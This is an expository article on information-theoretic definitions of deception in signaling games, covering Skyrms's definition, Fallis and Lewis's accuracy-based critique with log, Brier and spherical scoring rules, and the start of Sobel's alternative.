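# Information-theoretic definitions of deception in sender-receiver signaling games

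## Signaling games and the information a signal carries

A signaling game is a mathematical model of communication between two parties. The sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each party's payoff depends on the state and the act, and sometimes also on the resources used to send the signal. Philosophers, biologists and economists use such games to study how communication arises and what happens to it when the sender would benefit from the receiver's mistakes. An information-theoretic definition of deception identifies the deceptive signals in such a game using only the payoffs and how each signal changes the probabilities of the states. The philosopher Brian Skyrms published an influential definition of this kind in 2010, and much of the later work either amends it or argues against it.

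### Deception without intention

On the traditional philosophical definition, one person deceives another if and only if the first intentionally causes the second to have a false belief. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, argue that this is too narrow for two reasons. First, many signals produce no outright belief. A weather report may only make someone somewhat more confident of rain, and a big bet in poker may create just enough doubt that the opponent folds. Second, many insects have evolved an appearance that misleads their predators or prey, but a butterfly presumably has no intentions about what a bird believes. Bacteria also send and receive signals, and they have neither beliefs nor intentions. A definition based on mental states excludes all these cases regardless of what the signals do.

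In the traditional definition, intention distinguishes deceiving someone from misleading them by accident. Most researchers on animal deception instead make this distinction by whether the sender benefits. If sending a misleading signal benefits the sender, natural selection or learning will reinforce it, so the receivers' repeated errors are not accidental. But in a review of Skyrms's book *Signals*, Paternotte remarked that conclusions about deception are somewhat less striking once the concept no longer involves intention.

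The framework applies to senders with or without minds. In *Signals* (2008 draft), Skyrms points out that the state a sender observes could be "what I want to communicate", and the receiver's act could be to conclude that the sender meant that. The framework also covers signaling "where no plausible account of mental life is available".

### Lewis's game

The philosopher David Lewis (not Peter Lewis, Fallis's coauthor) introduced the model in 1969 to explain how words could have conventional meanings without a prior agreement in words. In its simplest form there are two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. Each state has one right act, and both players receive 1 if the receiver performs it and 0 otherwise. The table lists the sender's payoff first.

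| | Act 1 | Act 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| State 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In *Signals that make a Difference*, Calcott, Griffiths and Pocheville illustrate the game with a story from the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church watched the British army and hung one lantern in the steeple if it came by land, two if by sea. Paul Revere, on the opposite shore, saw only the lanterns and rode off to give the matching warning. One lantern for sea and two for land would have worked equally well.

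A sender's strategy assigns a signal to each state, and a receiver's strategy assigns an act to each signal. With two states, two signals and two acts, each side has four strategies, which makes sixteen possible pairs. Martínez (2019), in *Deception as cooperation*, calls such a pair a code. Two codes always produce the right act, and Lewis called these signaling systems. Two others always produce the wrong act, and the remaining twelve succeed half the time.

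The lantern signals in this set-up have no meaning beforehand and get their meaning from how the sexton and Revere use them. If sender and receiver both swap the two signals throughout a code, they get another code with exactly the same payoffs.

Lewis assumed that sender and receiver have the same interests. To model a conflict, one changes only the payoffs, so that the two players prefer different acts in at least one state.

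### Equilibrium, separating and pooling

A player's best response is the strategy with the highest expected payoff against the other player's strategy. An equilibrium is a code in which each strategy is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The equilibrium is strict if any such change would leave the player who makes it worse off.

Fallis and Lewis assume throughout that the receiver plays a best response. The receiver therefore acts as if it knew the sender's strategy, although evolution or long experience can produce the same behavior without any knowledge. Under this assumption, a sender's success at deception does not depend on the receiver being ill-informed or irrational. For example, poker players get bluffed even though they know that opponents bluff.

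A separating strategy uses a different signal in each state, and a pooling strategy uses the same signal in all of them. Pooling can be an equilibrium even when the players have identical interests. Suppose state 2 occurs 90 percent of the time, the sender always sends signal 1, and the receiver always performs act 2. Both succeed 90 percent of the time. The receiver cannot improve on this because the signal is uninformative, and the sender cannot either because the receiver ignores the signal.

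Games with three or more states also allow partial pooling, in which some states share a signal and others do not. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) gives a three-state example in which the sender uses one signal for state 1 and another for both states 2 and 3. The receiver responds to the shared signal with the act for state 3. If the states are equally likely, this code succeeds two-thirds of the time.

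In a given state, a sender may also use a mixed strategy, sending one signal with some probability and another the rest of the time. A population has the same overall effect if some senders always use one signal in that state and the others always use another.

### How a code comes to be used

Lewis's players chose their strategies rationally. Skyrms replaced the choosing with evolution or learning, and this is what allows the model to apply to insects and bacteria. The standard model of evolution here is the replicator dynamics. Let x_i be the share of a large population that uses strategy i, W_i the average payoff of that strategy, and W the average payoff in the population. Then

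dx_i/dt = x_i (W_i − W).

A strategy spreads when it does better than average and declines when it does worse.

Lewis's game is simple enough to work through. Take a population of senders and a population of receivers who meet at random, and leave aside the strategies that ignore the state or the signal. "Straight" senders use signal 1 for state 1 and signal 2 for state 2, while "crossed" senders do the reverse. Straight receivers answer signal 1 with act 1 and signal 2 with act 2, and crossed receivers do the reverse. Let x be the share of straight senders and y the share of straight receivers. A straight sender succeeds only with a straight receiver and so earns y on average. A crossed sender earns 1 − y. Putting these payoffs into the replicator equation, and doing the same for the receivers, gives

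dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2y − 1)
dy/dt = y(1 − y)(2x − 1).

Straight senders therefore spread exactly when more than half of the receivers are straight, and straight receivers spread exactly when more than half of the senders are straight. Both populations end up entirely straight if x and y initially sum to slightly more than 1, and entirely crossed if they sum to slightly less. Both outcomes are signaling systems, so a small chance difference in the starting proportions determines what each signal will mean.

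Populations do not always reach a signaling system. *Some dynamics of signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2014) shows that when the two states are not equally likely, some populations end with receivers who always perform the act for the more likely state. With three or more states, some populations get stuck in partial pooling. In numerical trials that Martínez cites, just under 5 percent of starting points never reached a signaling system when there were three equally likely states.

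Trial-and-error learning by a single pair of players gives similar results. LaCroix (2025), in *Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals*, describes it with urns. The sender has one urn for each state, containing a ball for each signal, and the receiver has one urn for each signal, containing a ball for each act. Each player draws a ball from the relevant urn, does what it indicates, and puts it back. After a success, each also adds another ball of the same type. Successful behavior becomes more probable, although neither player has any view of the game as a whole. On average the process follows the replicator dynamics, and in Lewis's game with two equally likely states it converges to a signaling system with probability 1.

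### Measuring the information in a signal

Once a sender has a strategy, its signals are evidence about the state. How strong the evidence is follows from Bayes' rule:

P(S|M) = P(M|S) P(S) / P(M).

Here P(S) is the prior, the probability of state S before the signal arrives, and P(S|M) is the posterior, its probability given signal M.

In a simple example, a hawk is near a flock of birds a quarter of the time. A sentinel gives an alarm call 90 percent of the time when a hawk is near and 10 percent of the time when none is. The probability of a call is therefore 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.30. A call raises the probability of a hawk from 0.25 to 0.225/0.30 = 0.75, while silence lowers it to 0.025/0.70, or about 0.04. If hiding from a real hawk and feeding when there is none are worth the same, the best response is to hide after a call and feed otherwise. A bird that does this acts correctly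 90 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for one that ignores the sentinel and always feeds.

Skyrms identifies these probabilities with relative frequencies in the population, not with anyone's degrees of belief. Birch explains this in *Propositional content in signalling systems* and notes that the identification is more doubtful for finite populations than for the infinite ones in the models. The posteriors would be the same whether the sentinel gave false alarms because of poor eyesight or because it wanted to clear the other birds off the food.

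Skyrms defines the information in signal M in favor of state S as

log2 P(S|M) − log2 P(S).

The result is measured in bits. It is positive if the signal raises the probability of the state, negative if the signal lowers it, and zero if the signal doesn't change it. For the alarm call, the result is log2(0.75/0.25), or about 1.58 bits, for a hawk and −1.58 bits for no hawk. The list of these values for all the states is the signal's informational content, or content vector. The content vector of the call is <1.58, −1.58>, and that of silence is <−2.81, 0.36>. If a signal reduces the probability of a state to zero, the entry for that state is minus infinity.

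A single figure for the quantity of information in a signal comes from averaging the entries, with the posteriors as weights:

Σ P(S|M) log2 [P(S|M)/P(S)], summed over all states S.

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For the call it is 0.75 × 1.58 − 0.25 × 1.58, or about 0.79 bits. For silence it is about 0.25 bits. The average of these values, weighted by how often each signal occurs, is the mutual information between signals and states, here about 0.41 bits. Revere's lanterns carried more information. If land and sea were equally likely beforehand, either signal raised the probability of one of them from 0.5 to 1, which is a full bit.

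The divergence is never negative. The call carries 0.79 bits every time, including the one call in four that comes when there is no hawk. The quantity of information therefore measures how far a signal moves the probabilities, but not whether it moves them toward the truth.

The information a signal carries about the state is also independent of what the receiver does. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, stress that informational content, which they prefer to record as the list of posteriors (<0.75, 0.25> for the call), depends only on the priors and the sender's strategy. In the two codes of Lewis's game that always lead to the wrong act, the signals carry as much information about the state as they do in a signaling system. Skyrms's parallel measure for acts compares the probability of an act given the signal with its overall probability, so even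 this measures only correlation. Calcott and colleagues show that a by-product signal that never reaches the receiver can carry as much information about the act as the signal that causes it.

### Why this content cannot be false

Skyrms's account of content is incompatible with the natural definition of a deceptive signal as one whose content is false. The account does allow some signals to have the kind of content a sentence has, namely that the actual state is one of those the signal does not rule out. In Birch's example, a signal with the vector <1.26, 0.68, −∞, −∞> has the content "state 1 or state 2".

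Birch then proves that such content is never false. For the content of a signal M to be false, the sender would have to send M at least once in a state S that M rules out. M rules out S only if P(S|M) = 0. But if the probabilities are frequencies of actual use, P(S|M) = 0 means that the sender never sends M in S, which contradicts the first requirement.

If the flock's sentinel called only at hawks, the vector of the call would be <2, −∞> and its content would be "hawk". False alarms make the second entry finite, so the call no longer rules anything out. Its content becomes "hawk or no hawk", which is true on every occasion, so a call given when there is no hawk is still true. Similarly, vervet monkeys sometimes give their leopard alarm on seeing a cheetah. On a purely informational account, the call has meant "leopard or cheetah" all along, so giving it for a cheetah is not a mistake, even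 though we would like to call it one.

A signal's content vector is the same at every use, so a definition of deception that uses only these tools must also draw on something that varies between uses, such as the actual state. When the sentinel calls and no hawk is present, the call raises the probability of the hawk state, which does not obtain, from 0.25 to 0.75. Skyrms calls this misinformation and bases his definition of deception on it.

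## Skyrms's definition and the game that illustrates it

In *Signals* (2010), Skyrms writes that if "misinformation is sent systematically and benefits the sender at the expense of the receiver", he will follow the biologists and call it deception. The definition, which Fallis and Lewis quote in full, has four conditions:

- the signal carries misinformation about the state in which the sender sends it;
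- the sender sends it systematically;
- the sender benefits;
- the receiver bears a cost.

### What each condition does

A signal M carries misinformation in state S if it lowers the probability of that state, P(S|M) < P(S), or raises the probability of some other state S′, P(S′|M) > P(S′). With only two states, each condition implies the other because the probabilities sum to 1. The sentinel's false alarm, for example, meets both. With three or more states, a signal can raise the probability of both the true state and a false one, and the main objections to this definition concern such signals.

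Misinformation in this sense is very common. Any signal that changes the probabilities must raise the probability of some state, so if senders also use it in another state, it carries misinformation there. When the sentinel overlooks a hawk and stays silent, its silence lowers the probability of the true state, but we would not call this deception. The first condition admits many such innocent errors, which the other three have to exclude.

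The word "systematically" excludes isolated mistakes. The definition sets no minimum frequency, and repetition alone would not make a signal deceptive, since a sentinel with poor eyesight may give false alarms all its life. When Fallis and Lewis restate the view behind the definition, they omit the word and use the sender's benefit to explain why the signal recurs.

Sender benefit replaces intention as the way to distinguish deception from accident, because selection or learning reinforces signals that benefit the sender. Fallis and Lewis concede that, ideally, we should be able to define what something is without explaining why it occurs. They make an exception here because they think this explanation is what distinguishes a deceptive signal from a merely misleading one.

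The individual sender doesn't have to be the one that benefits. Artiga and Paternotte describe hypothetical animals whose misleading signals reduce their own chances of survival but help their relatives enough to outweigh the loss. Fallis and Lewis count this as a benefit to the sender's genes, and they think Skyrms intended an equally broad notion of benefit.

The last condition, "at the expense of the receiver", limits deception to cases in which the sender gains and the receiver loses. Skyrms grants that one could argue over whether to include it, but adds, "I do not think that much hangs on the choice."

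All four conditions seem to hold in field experiments on capuchin monkeys. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, describe how researchers put pieces of banana on feeding platforms and recorded the monkeys' alarm calls. Some monkeys gave the urgent call for a predator on the ground when there was none, which is misinformation. Nearly all of these callers were subordinates trying to take food from a more dominant monkey, so the calls followed a pattern. About 40 percent of the calls made nearby dominant monkeys flee and lose their place at the platform. When that happened, the caller got more food about 70 percent of the time. Researchers can observe all of this without taking a view on what the caller intended.

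### The three-state game

Skyrms illustrates the definition with a game in which the players' interests partly conflict. Fallis and Lewis turn it into a story about a simple animal species. The females are the senders, and the state is whether the female is terrestrial, amphibious or purely aquatic. The males are the receivers, and a male's act is choosing where to mate. The female's payoff is listed first.

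| | Act 1 (dry land) | Act 2 (water) | Act 3 (beach) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 (terrestrial) | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| State 2 (amphibious) | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| State 3 (purely aquatic) | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

A pair of zeros means that mating fails. Terrestrial females can mate on dry land or on the beach, amphibious females on the beach or in the water, and purely aquatic females only in the water. The three types are equally common, sending a signal does not reduce the sender's payoff, and the animals' meeting place gives no information about the female's type.

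Both animals want the water when the female is purely aquatic, but they disagree when she is one of the other two types. The female then does much better on the beach (10 instead of 2), while the male does slightly worse there than at his preferred place (8 instead of 10). Both would still rather mate at the other's preferred place than not mate.

A male who gets no signal should choose the water, where his average payoff is 6.7, compared with 5.3 on the beach and 3.3 on dry land. If every female revealed her type, the male would take terrestrial females to dry land and the others to the water. He would always get 10, while terrestrial and amphibious females would get 2 each and aquatic females would get 10, an average of 4.7. Terrestrial and amphibious females therefore have a reason to withhold some information about their type, but they also have a reason to avoid being mistaken for aquatic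 females.

### The pooling code

Skyrms concentrates on a code that lets these females get what they want. Terrestrial and amphibious females send signal 1, and purely aquatic females send signal 2. Males choose the beach when they receive signal 1 and the water when they receive signal 2.

To check that the male's strategy is a best response, start with the posteriors. Two-thirds of all females send signal 1, so by Bayes' rule

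P(state 1 | signal 1) = (1 × 1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2.

The calculation for state 2 is the same, and state 3 drops to zero. Signal 1 therefore moves the probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). The male can now expect 5 from dry land, 5 from the water and 8 from the beach. The beach is not the best place for any one type of female, but it is a safe compromise between two types he cannot tell apart. After signal 2 he knows that the female is purely aquatic, and the water gives him 10.

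Each type of female gets 10, the highest payoff in the table, so the females cannot improve on their strategy either, and the code is an equilibrium. An amphibious female who sent signal 2 would end up in the water with a payoff of 2, and a terrestrial female who did so would get nothing.

The next table shows what happens in each state. The figures in parentheses are what the payoffs would be if the male knew the female's type.

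| State | Signal | Probabilities after the signal | Act | Female's payoff | Male's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 3 | 10 (2) | 8 (10) |
| 2 | 1 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 3 | 10 (2) | 8 (10) |
| 3 | 2 | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 10 (10) | 10 (10) |

In state 2, where the female is amphibious, signal 1 meets all four conditions. It raises the probability of a false state, terrestrial, from 1/3 to 1/2, which is misinformation. Amphibious females always send it, so its use is systematic. The female gets 10 instead of the 2 she would get if the male knew her type, and the male gets 8 instead of 10. She therefore deceives him on Skyrms's definition. The same reasoning applies to a terrestrial female, whose signal raises the probability that she is amphibious. Signal 2 is not deceptive, because it reveals the state exactly.

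Signal 1 meets the misinformation condition here only through the condition's second clause. Its content vector is <0.58, 0.58, −∞>, so in state 2 it raises the probability of the true state by as much as that of the false one. Its propositional content is "state 1 or state 2", which is true whenever a female sends it. Fallis and Lewis compare this to both types announcing that they are either terrestrial or amphibious. Skyrms calls such signals half-truths. In later work, Skyrms and Barrett hold that a signal's propositional content should be distinguished from the information it carries, but the 2010 definition uses only the information, so an informative and entirely true signal can be deceptive under it. Fallis (2015), in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*, objects that the receiver in such games is not misled and merely learns less than he could have.

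### Misinformation without deception

Two variations on the code show how the benefit condition works. In the first, one purely aquatic female in ten sends signal 1 by mistake. After signal 1, the probabilities of the three female types are now roughly 0.48, 0.48 and 0.05. The beach is still the male's best choice, because its expected payoff is 7.6 and the water's is 5.2. The mistaken female's signal carries misinformation because it lowers the probability of her true type from 0.33 to 0.05. The mistake may also recur at the same rate in every generation, and the male loses 10 because mating on the beach fails.

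But she also loses 10, so she has not deceived him. A biologist could distinguish the two cases from the payoffs alone, since they lead to different outcomes under the replicator dynamics. In state 3, signal 1 gives her nothing and signal 2 gives her 10, so the mistake becomes rarer. In state 2, signal 1 gives her 10 and signal 2 gives her 2, so selection preserves the shared signal.

The second variation is another equilibrium of the same game, which Martínez describes as the best one for the receiver. Terrestrial females have their own signal, while amphibious and purely aquatic females share the other. Males take females who send the first signal to dry land and those who send the shared signal to the water. In state 2, the shared signal moves the probabilities to (0, 1/2, 1/2). It raises the probability of a false state from 1/3 to 1/2, as in the pooling code, so it also carries misinformation.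 But the male takes the amphibious female to the water, as he would if he knew her type. She gets 2 and he gets 10, so his uncertainty changes neither payoff and the signal is not deceptive. Since the shift in probabilities is equally large in both codes, only the male's response explains why the signal is deceptive in the pooling code and not in this one.

### Full information as the baseline

A player gains or loses only relative to some baseline. Skyrms does not specify one in the definition, but Fallis and Lewis, like McWhirter, find that he compares each player's payoff with what that player would have received if the receiver had known the true state for certain (the full-information baseline).

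Applying it takes two steps. First, find the act a* that is best for the receiver in the actual state S. Then compare it with the act a that the receiver performs after the signal. If u is the sender's payoff and v the receiver's,

the sender benefits if u(S, a) > u(S, a*), and
the receiver bears a cost if v(S, a) < v(S, a*).

For signal 1 in state 2, a* is act 2 and a is act 3. The sender's payoff is higher from act 3 than from act 2 (10 > 2), and the receiver's is lower (8 < 10).

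On this baseline the receiver can never come out ahead, because no act gives it a higher payoff than a*. If the sender benefits, the receiver must have chosen a different act, since a* would have left the sender's payoff unchanged. When a* is the receiver's only best act, any other act gives it a lower payoff. The receiver therefore does worse whenever the sender benefits, and the fourth condition excludes nothing that the third has not already excluded. The exception is a state in which the receiver has two acts tied for best and the signal leads it to the one the sender prefers. No state in the mating game is like that, so Skyrms's verdict on the pooling code would be the same without the fourth condition.

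The definition also doesn't depend on the size of the loss. *Signaling games*, a set of lecture slides on Skyrms's book (Witzel 2010), notes that the sender gains 8 while the receiver loses only 2. Witzel points out that players who did not know their roles in advance, or who took turns, would choose the deceptive equilibrium. An animal that was sender and receiver equally often would average 9.3 per encounter under the pooling code, compared with 7.3 if all senders revealed their types. A signal can therefore be deceptive on Skyrms's definition even when it is part of an arrangement that both parties would accept beforehand.

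The comparison with full information is hypothetical, because no signal in use under the pooling code would tell the male that a female is amphibious. Comparing the outcome instead with what would happen if she sent no signal, or another signal available to her, can change the verdict on whether her signal is deceptive.

### Later uses of the definition

Other researchers soon used the definition in their models. Fallis and Lewis list Wagner's work on chaotic dynamics in signaling games (2012) and Bruner's on the disclosure of information (2015). In *Deception and the Evolution of Plasticity*, Smead (2014) studied when evolution favors individuals that can learn over those with fixed behavior. In earlier models, selection usually eliminated this flexibility when sender and receiver had the same interests. Smead compared common, opposed and partly aligned interests and found that partial alignment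 favored learning most, because flexible individuals did well by learning when to deceive others and when to trust their signals. Skyrms used a modified version of the three-state game to argue, against Kant, that every signal in a population could be deceptive.

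## When a signal leaves the receiver further from the truth

Skyrms's argument against Kant depends on the second clause of the misinformation condition, under which a signal carries misinformation if it raises the probability of any false state. In the game he uses, every signal rules out one false state, which raises the probability of another. Fallis and Lewis deny that such signals mislead anyone. They agree with Skyrms that a deceptive signal must move the probabilities away from the truth, but they think the misinformation condition tests for this poorly.

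### Eliminating a false state

In the main example, a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups and lets a passer-by turn one over. Suppose the ball is under the second cup and the passer-by turns over the third. Finding it empty moves the probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). This is progress, because the passer-by has ruled out a cup. On Skyrms's condition, however, the empty cup carries misinformation, because it raises the probability of the first cup from 1/3 to 1/2 and the ball is not there. The same happens whenever evidence rules out one false state, leaves another possible and does not favor any of the remaining states over the others.

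Signal 1 of the pooling code produces this same shift. If the empty cup doesn't mislead the passer-by, then an amphibious female who sends signal 1 doesn't mislead the male, who learns only that she is not purely aquatic. Fallis and Lewis accept this and conclude that she does not deceive him. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao also classify her signal as strategic withholding of information.

The condition also gives odd results when evidence arrives in stages. Suppose that state 1 is the true state and that the probabilities change twice:

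- from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), which raises false state 2;
- from (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), which raises false state 3.

Each step counts as misinformation, yet together they improve the receiver's beliefs, raising the probability of the true state from 1/3 to 1/2 and lowering that of both false ones. Undoing the first step would also count as misinformation, since it would raise the probability of state 3, which is false, from 1/5 back to 1/3. It is hard to see how a shift and its exact reversal could both lead away from the truth. Fallis and Lewis grant that two pieces of evidence can each mislead on their own and still help in combination. But in ordinary cases of this kind, the second piece does not mislead someone who already has the first, whereas here the second step counts as misinformation even for a receiver who has taken the first.

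### Scoring the whole posterior

Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal misleads if and only if it makes the probabilities, taken as a whole, less accurate. This requires a measure of accuracy. Two common ones assign an error to the posterior when S is the true state:

Log error = −log2 P(S|M)

Brier error = (1 − P(S|M))² + Σ P(S′|M)², summed over all false states S′.

Both errors are zero when the receiver assigns probability 1 to the true state. The Brier error cannot exceed 2, while the log error has no upper limit.

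The log error depends only on the probability of the true state. A signal changes this error by the negative of the true state's entry in the signal's content vector. Under the log rule, a signal therefore misleads exactly when it lowers the probability of the true state, which is the first clause of Skyrms's condition without the second. Fallis and Lewis remark that this rule would have suited Skyrms, since he measures the quantity of information with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which equals the log error when used to compare certainty about the true state with the posterior.

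The Brier error also depends on how the remaining probability is distributed among the false states. For a given probability of the true state, the error is smallest when the false states share the remainder equally and largest when one of them has all of it. With only two states, the one false state always has all of the remainder, so the two rules always give the same result. For example, the sentinel's false alarm lowers the probability of "no hawk" from 0.75 to 0.25 and misleads the flock under either rule.

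Both rules remove the oddity in the two-step sequence, since the Brier error falls from 0.67 to 0.56 to 0.38 and the log error from 1.58 to 1.32 to 1. Neither rule classifies the pooling code as deceptive, because in state 2, signal 1 reduces the Brier error from 0.67 to 0.50 and the log error from 1.58 to 1.

Fallis and Lewis contrast this with a mixed code for the same game. Terrestrial females send signal 1 with probability 7/9 and signal 2 with probability 2/9. Amphibious females do the reverse, and purely aquatic females always send signal 3. It is as if most terrestrial and amphibious females reported their type truthfully and the rest claimed to be the other type. After signal 1, the probabilities of the three types are (7/9, 2/9, 0), and the male's expected payoff is 8 on the beach, 7.8 on dry land and 2.2 in the water. He chooses the beach, as he does after signal 2, so every female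 and every male gets the same payoff as under the pooling code. This code is also an equilibrium.

An amphibious female who sends signal 1 now lowers the probability of her true type from 1/3 to 2/9. The Brier error rises from 0.67 to (7/9)² + (7/9)² = 1.21, and the log error from 1.58 to 2.17, so she misleads the male under both rules. Both codes contain misinformation under Skyrms's condition, but only the mixed one contains a misleading signal under the accuracy test.

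Males still learn more about amphibious females from the mixed code, which sometimes misleads them, than from the pooling code, which never does. Amphibious females send signal 2 seven times out of nine, and the Brier error is then only 0.10. Averaged over both signals, the error in state 2 is 0.35, compared with 0.50 under the pooling code. The accuracy test applies to one signal in one state, so its results do not rank codes.

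### Where the accuracy measures disagree

Fallis and Lewis do not choose between the log and Brier rules, because their argument does not depend on the choice. The essay *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* uses the log rule, and a reader's comment on it describes a case where the choice does matter. Someone is searching for an object that is equally likely to be north, east, south or west, and meets a witness who knows where it is. Two-thirds of witnesses want to help and tell the truth. The others want to hinder the search, so they name the opposite direction. The seeker knows these proportions.

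Suppose the object is north and a hostile witness says "south". By Bayes' rule, the probability of south rises from 1/4 to 2/3, and that of north rises from 1/4 to 1/3. East and west drop to zero. The log error falls from 2 to 1.58, so the seeker is closer to the truth by the log rule. The Brier error rises from 0.75 to 0.89, because one false state now has most of the probability. The Brier rule seems clearly better here, since the seeker will walk in the opposite direction from the object.

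Yet the feature of the Brier rule that gives the right answer here causes trouble when evidence rules out a false state. Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, discusses an example from Fallis and Lewis (2016). State 1 is true, and evidence eliminates state 3 without favoring either of the other two. The probabilities go from (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) to (1/3, 2/3, 0), and the Brier error rises slightly, from 0.875 to 0.889. Fallis and Lewis argue that researchers make progress by ruling out false hypotheses, so a rule under which doing so can increase the error does not measure accuracy.

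Lewis and Fallis, in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, turn the argument into a principle called Elimination, which says that if the probability of a false state drops to zero and the other probabilities keep their ratios, accuracy should improve. They later add an exception for cases in which the true state started with zero probability. In their example, a detective thinks Tom, the actual murderer, is less likely to be guilty than Dick or Harry. Clearing Harry moves the probabilities from (1/7, 3/7, 3/7) to (1/4, 3/4, 0), and the Brier error rises from 1.10 to 1.13. If the detective starts with more suspects and clears the innocent ones one at a time, the error keeps rising until only Tom and one other remain, then falls to zero when the detective clears the other.

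The same numbers fit the mating game. Suppose that one female in seven is amphibious, while terrestrial and purely aquatic females make up three-sevenths each. After signal 1 of the pooling code, the female is terrestrial with probability 3/4 and amphibious with probability 1/4. The code still works, because the beach remains the male's best choice, with an expected payoff of 8 against 7.5 on dry land. But an amphibious female's signal now raises the Brier error from 1.10 to 1.13, so under the Brier rule she misleads the male merely because her type is rare. Whether withholding information counts as deception can therefore depend on which rule is used.

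In *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024) reconstruct several such cases from the history of science. The Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 ruled out a stationary ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. It did not distinguish between an ether that the Earth drags along and no ether at all, which is the truth. If a physicist of the time gave a probability of 0.48 to a stationary ether, 0.48 to a dragged ether and 0.04 to no ether, the result raised the Brier error from 1.38 to 1.69. Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson estimated these initial probabilities themselves, but they show that the error rises over a large range of starting points.

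Dunn replies that ruling out a false state can mislead, because some false states are closer to the truth than others. In Dunn's example, someone considers three true propositions, A, B and C, initially giving A a probability of 0.2 and B and C about 0.8 each. Almost all of that 0.8 belongs to a single state in which B and C are true and A is false. Learning A eliminates that state. A is now certain, but B and C fall to about 0.03 each, which Dunn calls a bad trade. Accuracy still improves under the log rule, because the probability of the true state, in which all three propositions are true, rises from 0.003 to 0.016.

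Lewis and Fallis answer that closeness to the truth differs from accuracy, and that it plays no role in the murder case because Dick is no closer to being Tom than Harry is. Schoenfield, in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, argues that an acceptable accuracy measure can take closeness into account. But Lewis and colleagues find that weighting the Brier rule for closeness repairs only some of their historical cases. The wider dispute remains open. Schwarz is inclined to agree that eliminations reveal a flaw in the popular measures, while Park, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, considers Lewis and Fallis's conclusions somewhat hasty.

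A less familiar measure, the spherical rule, does better on the examples so far. Its error is

1 − P(S|M) / √(Σ P(S′|M)²), where the sum runs over all states, including the true one.

Lewis and Fallis report that this rule satisfies Elimination. The rule also counts the hostile witness as misleading, as the table shows. Each cell gives the error before and after the signal.

| Signal | Log error | Brier error | Spherical error |
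|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling code, signal 1 in state 2 | 1.58 → 1.00 | 0.67 → 0.50 | 0.42 → 0.29 |
| Mixed code, signal 1 in state 2 | 1.58 → 2.17 | 0.67 → 1.21 | 0.42 → 0.73 |
| Pooling code, amphibious females rare | 2.81 → 2.00 | 1.10 → 1.13 | 0.77 → 0.68 |
| "South" when the object is north | 2.00 → 1.58 | 0.75 → 0.89 | 0.50 → 0.55 |

But Elimination itself has an awkward consequence, as another comment on the same essay shows. In the comment's example, 49 of every hundred strangers are good and truthful, 49 are evil and truthful, and 2 are evil liars. One of the liars, asked "Are you good?", answers yes. The answer eliminates "evil and truthful" and leaves the other two states in their original ratio, so by Elimination it improves accuracy. The probability of the true state, "evil liar", even rises from 0.02 to 0.04. Yet the probability that the stranger is good rises from 0.49 to 0.96.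 If the model had only two states, good and evil, the answer would be misleading by every measure discussed here. Whether the answer counts as misleading therefore depends on how finely the modeler divides the states. Fallis and Lewis accept a similar result for predatory fireflies that imitate a mating signal, although they admit that the imitation seems deceptive.

### Weighting errors by their effect on the act

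The comment about the lost object suggests a different remedy. The seeker acts on the whole distribution, so perhaps errors should count in proportion to their effect on what the seeker does. Suppose walking toward the object is worth 2, walking at a right angle to it 1, and walking away from it 0. Before meeting the witness, the seeker expects 1 from any direction. After hearing "south", the seeker expects 1.33 from going south but gets 0 because the object is north.

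This weighting can also change which of two lies is worse. In the population described, no witness says "east" when the object is north. A witness who did would reduce the seeker's probability of north to zero, making the log error infinite and the Brier error 1.56, both far worse than after "south". But the seeker would then walk east and get 1, the same as the average from guessing. "South" therefore does more harm, even though it leaves the seeker with more accurate probabilities.

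Accuracy and practical loss are related. Levinstein explains that one can assign a degree of belief an expected loss by averaging over the good and bad decisions it might lead to. Under some natural assumptions, this procedure produces the kinds of inaccuracy measures that philosophers already accept. A general accuracy measure therefore covers a range of possible decisions. Since a signaling game contains one particular decision with known payoffs, one might use those payoffs directly instead.

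There is good reason to separate a signal's effect on the receiver's beliefs from its effect on the receiver's payoff, as the mating game shows. Without a signal, the male chooses the water and gets 10 with an amphibious female. Signal 1 of the pooling code sends him to the beach, where he gets 8. Judged by his payoff, the signal misleads him in state 2, although it makes his probabilities more accurate on every measure in the table. The mixed code leads to the same acts, so a payoff measure cannot distinguish a female who withholds her type from one who signals the wrong type. It would also merge two of Skyrms's conditions, since a signal could no longer mislead a receiver without reducing the receiver's payoff.

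### Comparing a message with the alternatives

The economist Joel Sobel keeps these questions apart and also changes the comparison. Fallis and Lewis compare the posterior with the prior. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, compares it with the beliefs that the sender could have produced by sending something else. Let μ(·|m) be the receiver's probabilities after message m. Then m is deceptive in state θ if there is another message n, with μ(θ|n) > 0, such that

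μ(·|m) = p μ(·|n) + (1 − p) ρ

for some number p with 0 ≤ p < 1 and some distribution ρ that gives θ probability zero. In words, the beliefs after m are a mixture of the beliefs after n and beliefs that are completely wrong. Equivalently, replacing n with m changes the receiver's beliefs and multiplies the probability of the true state by a factor no larger than that for any other state that n leaves possible.

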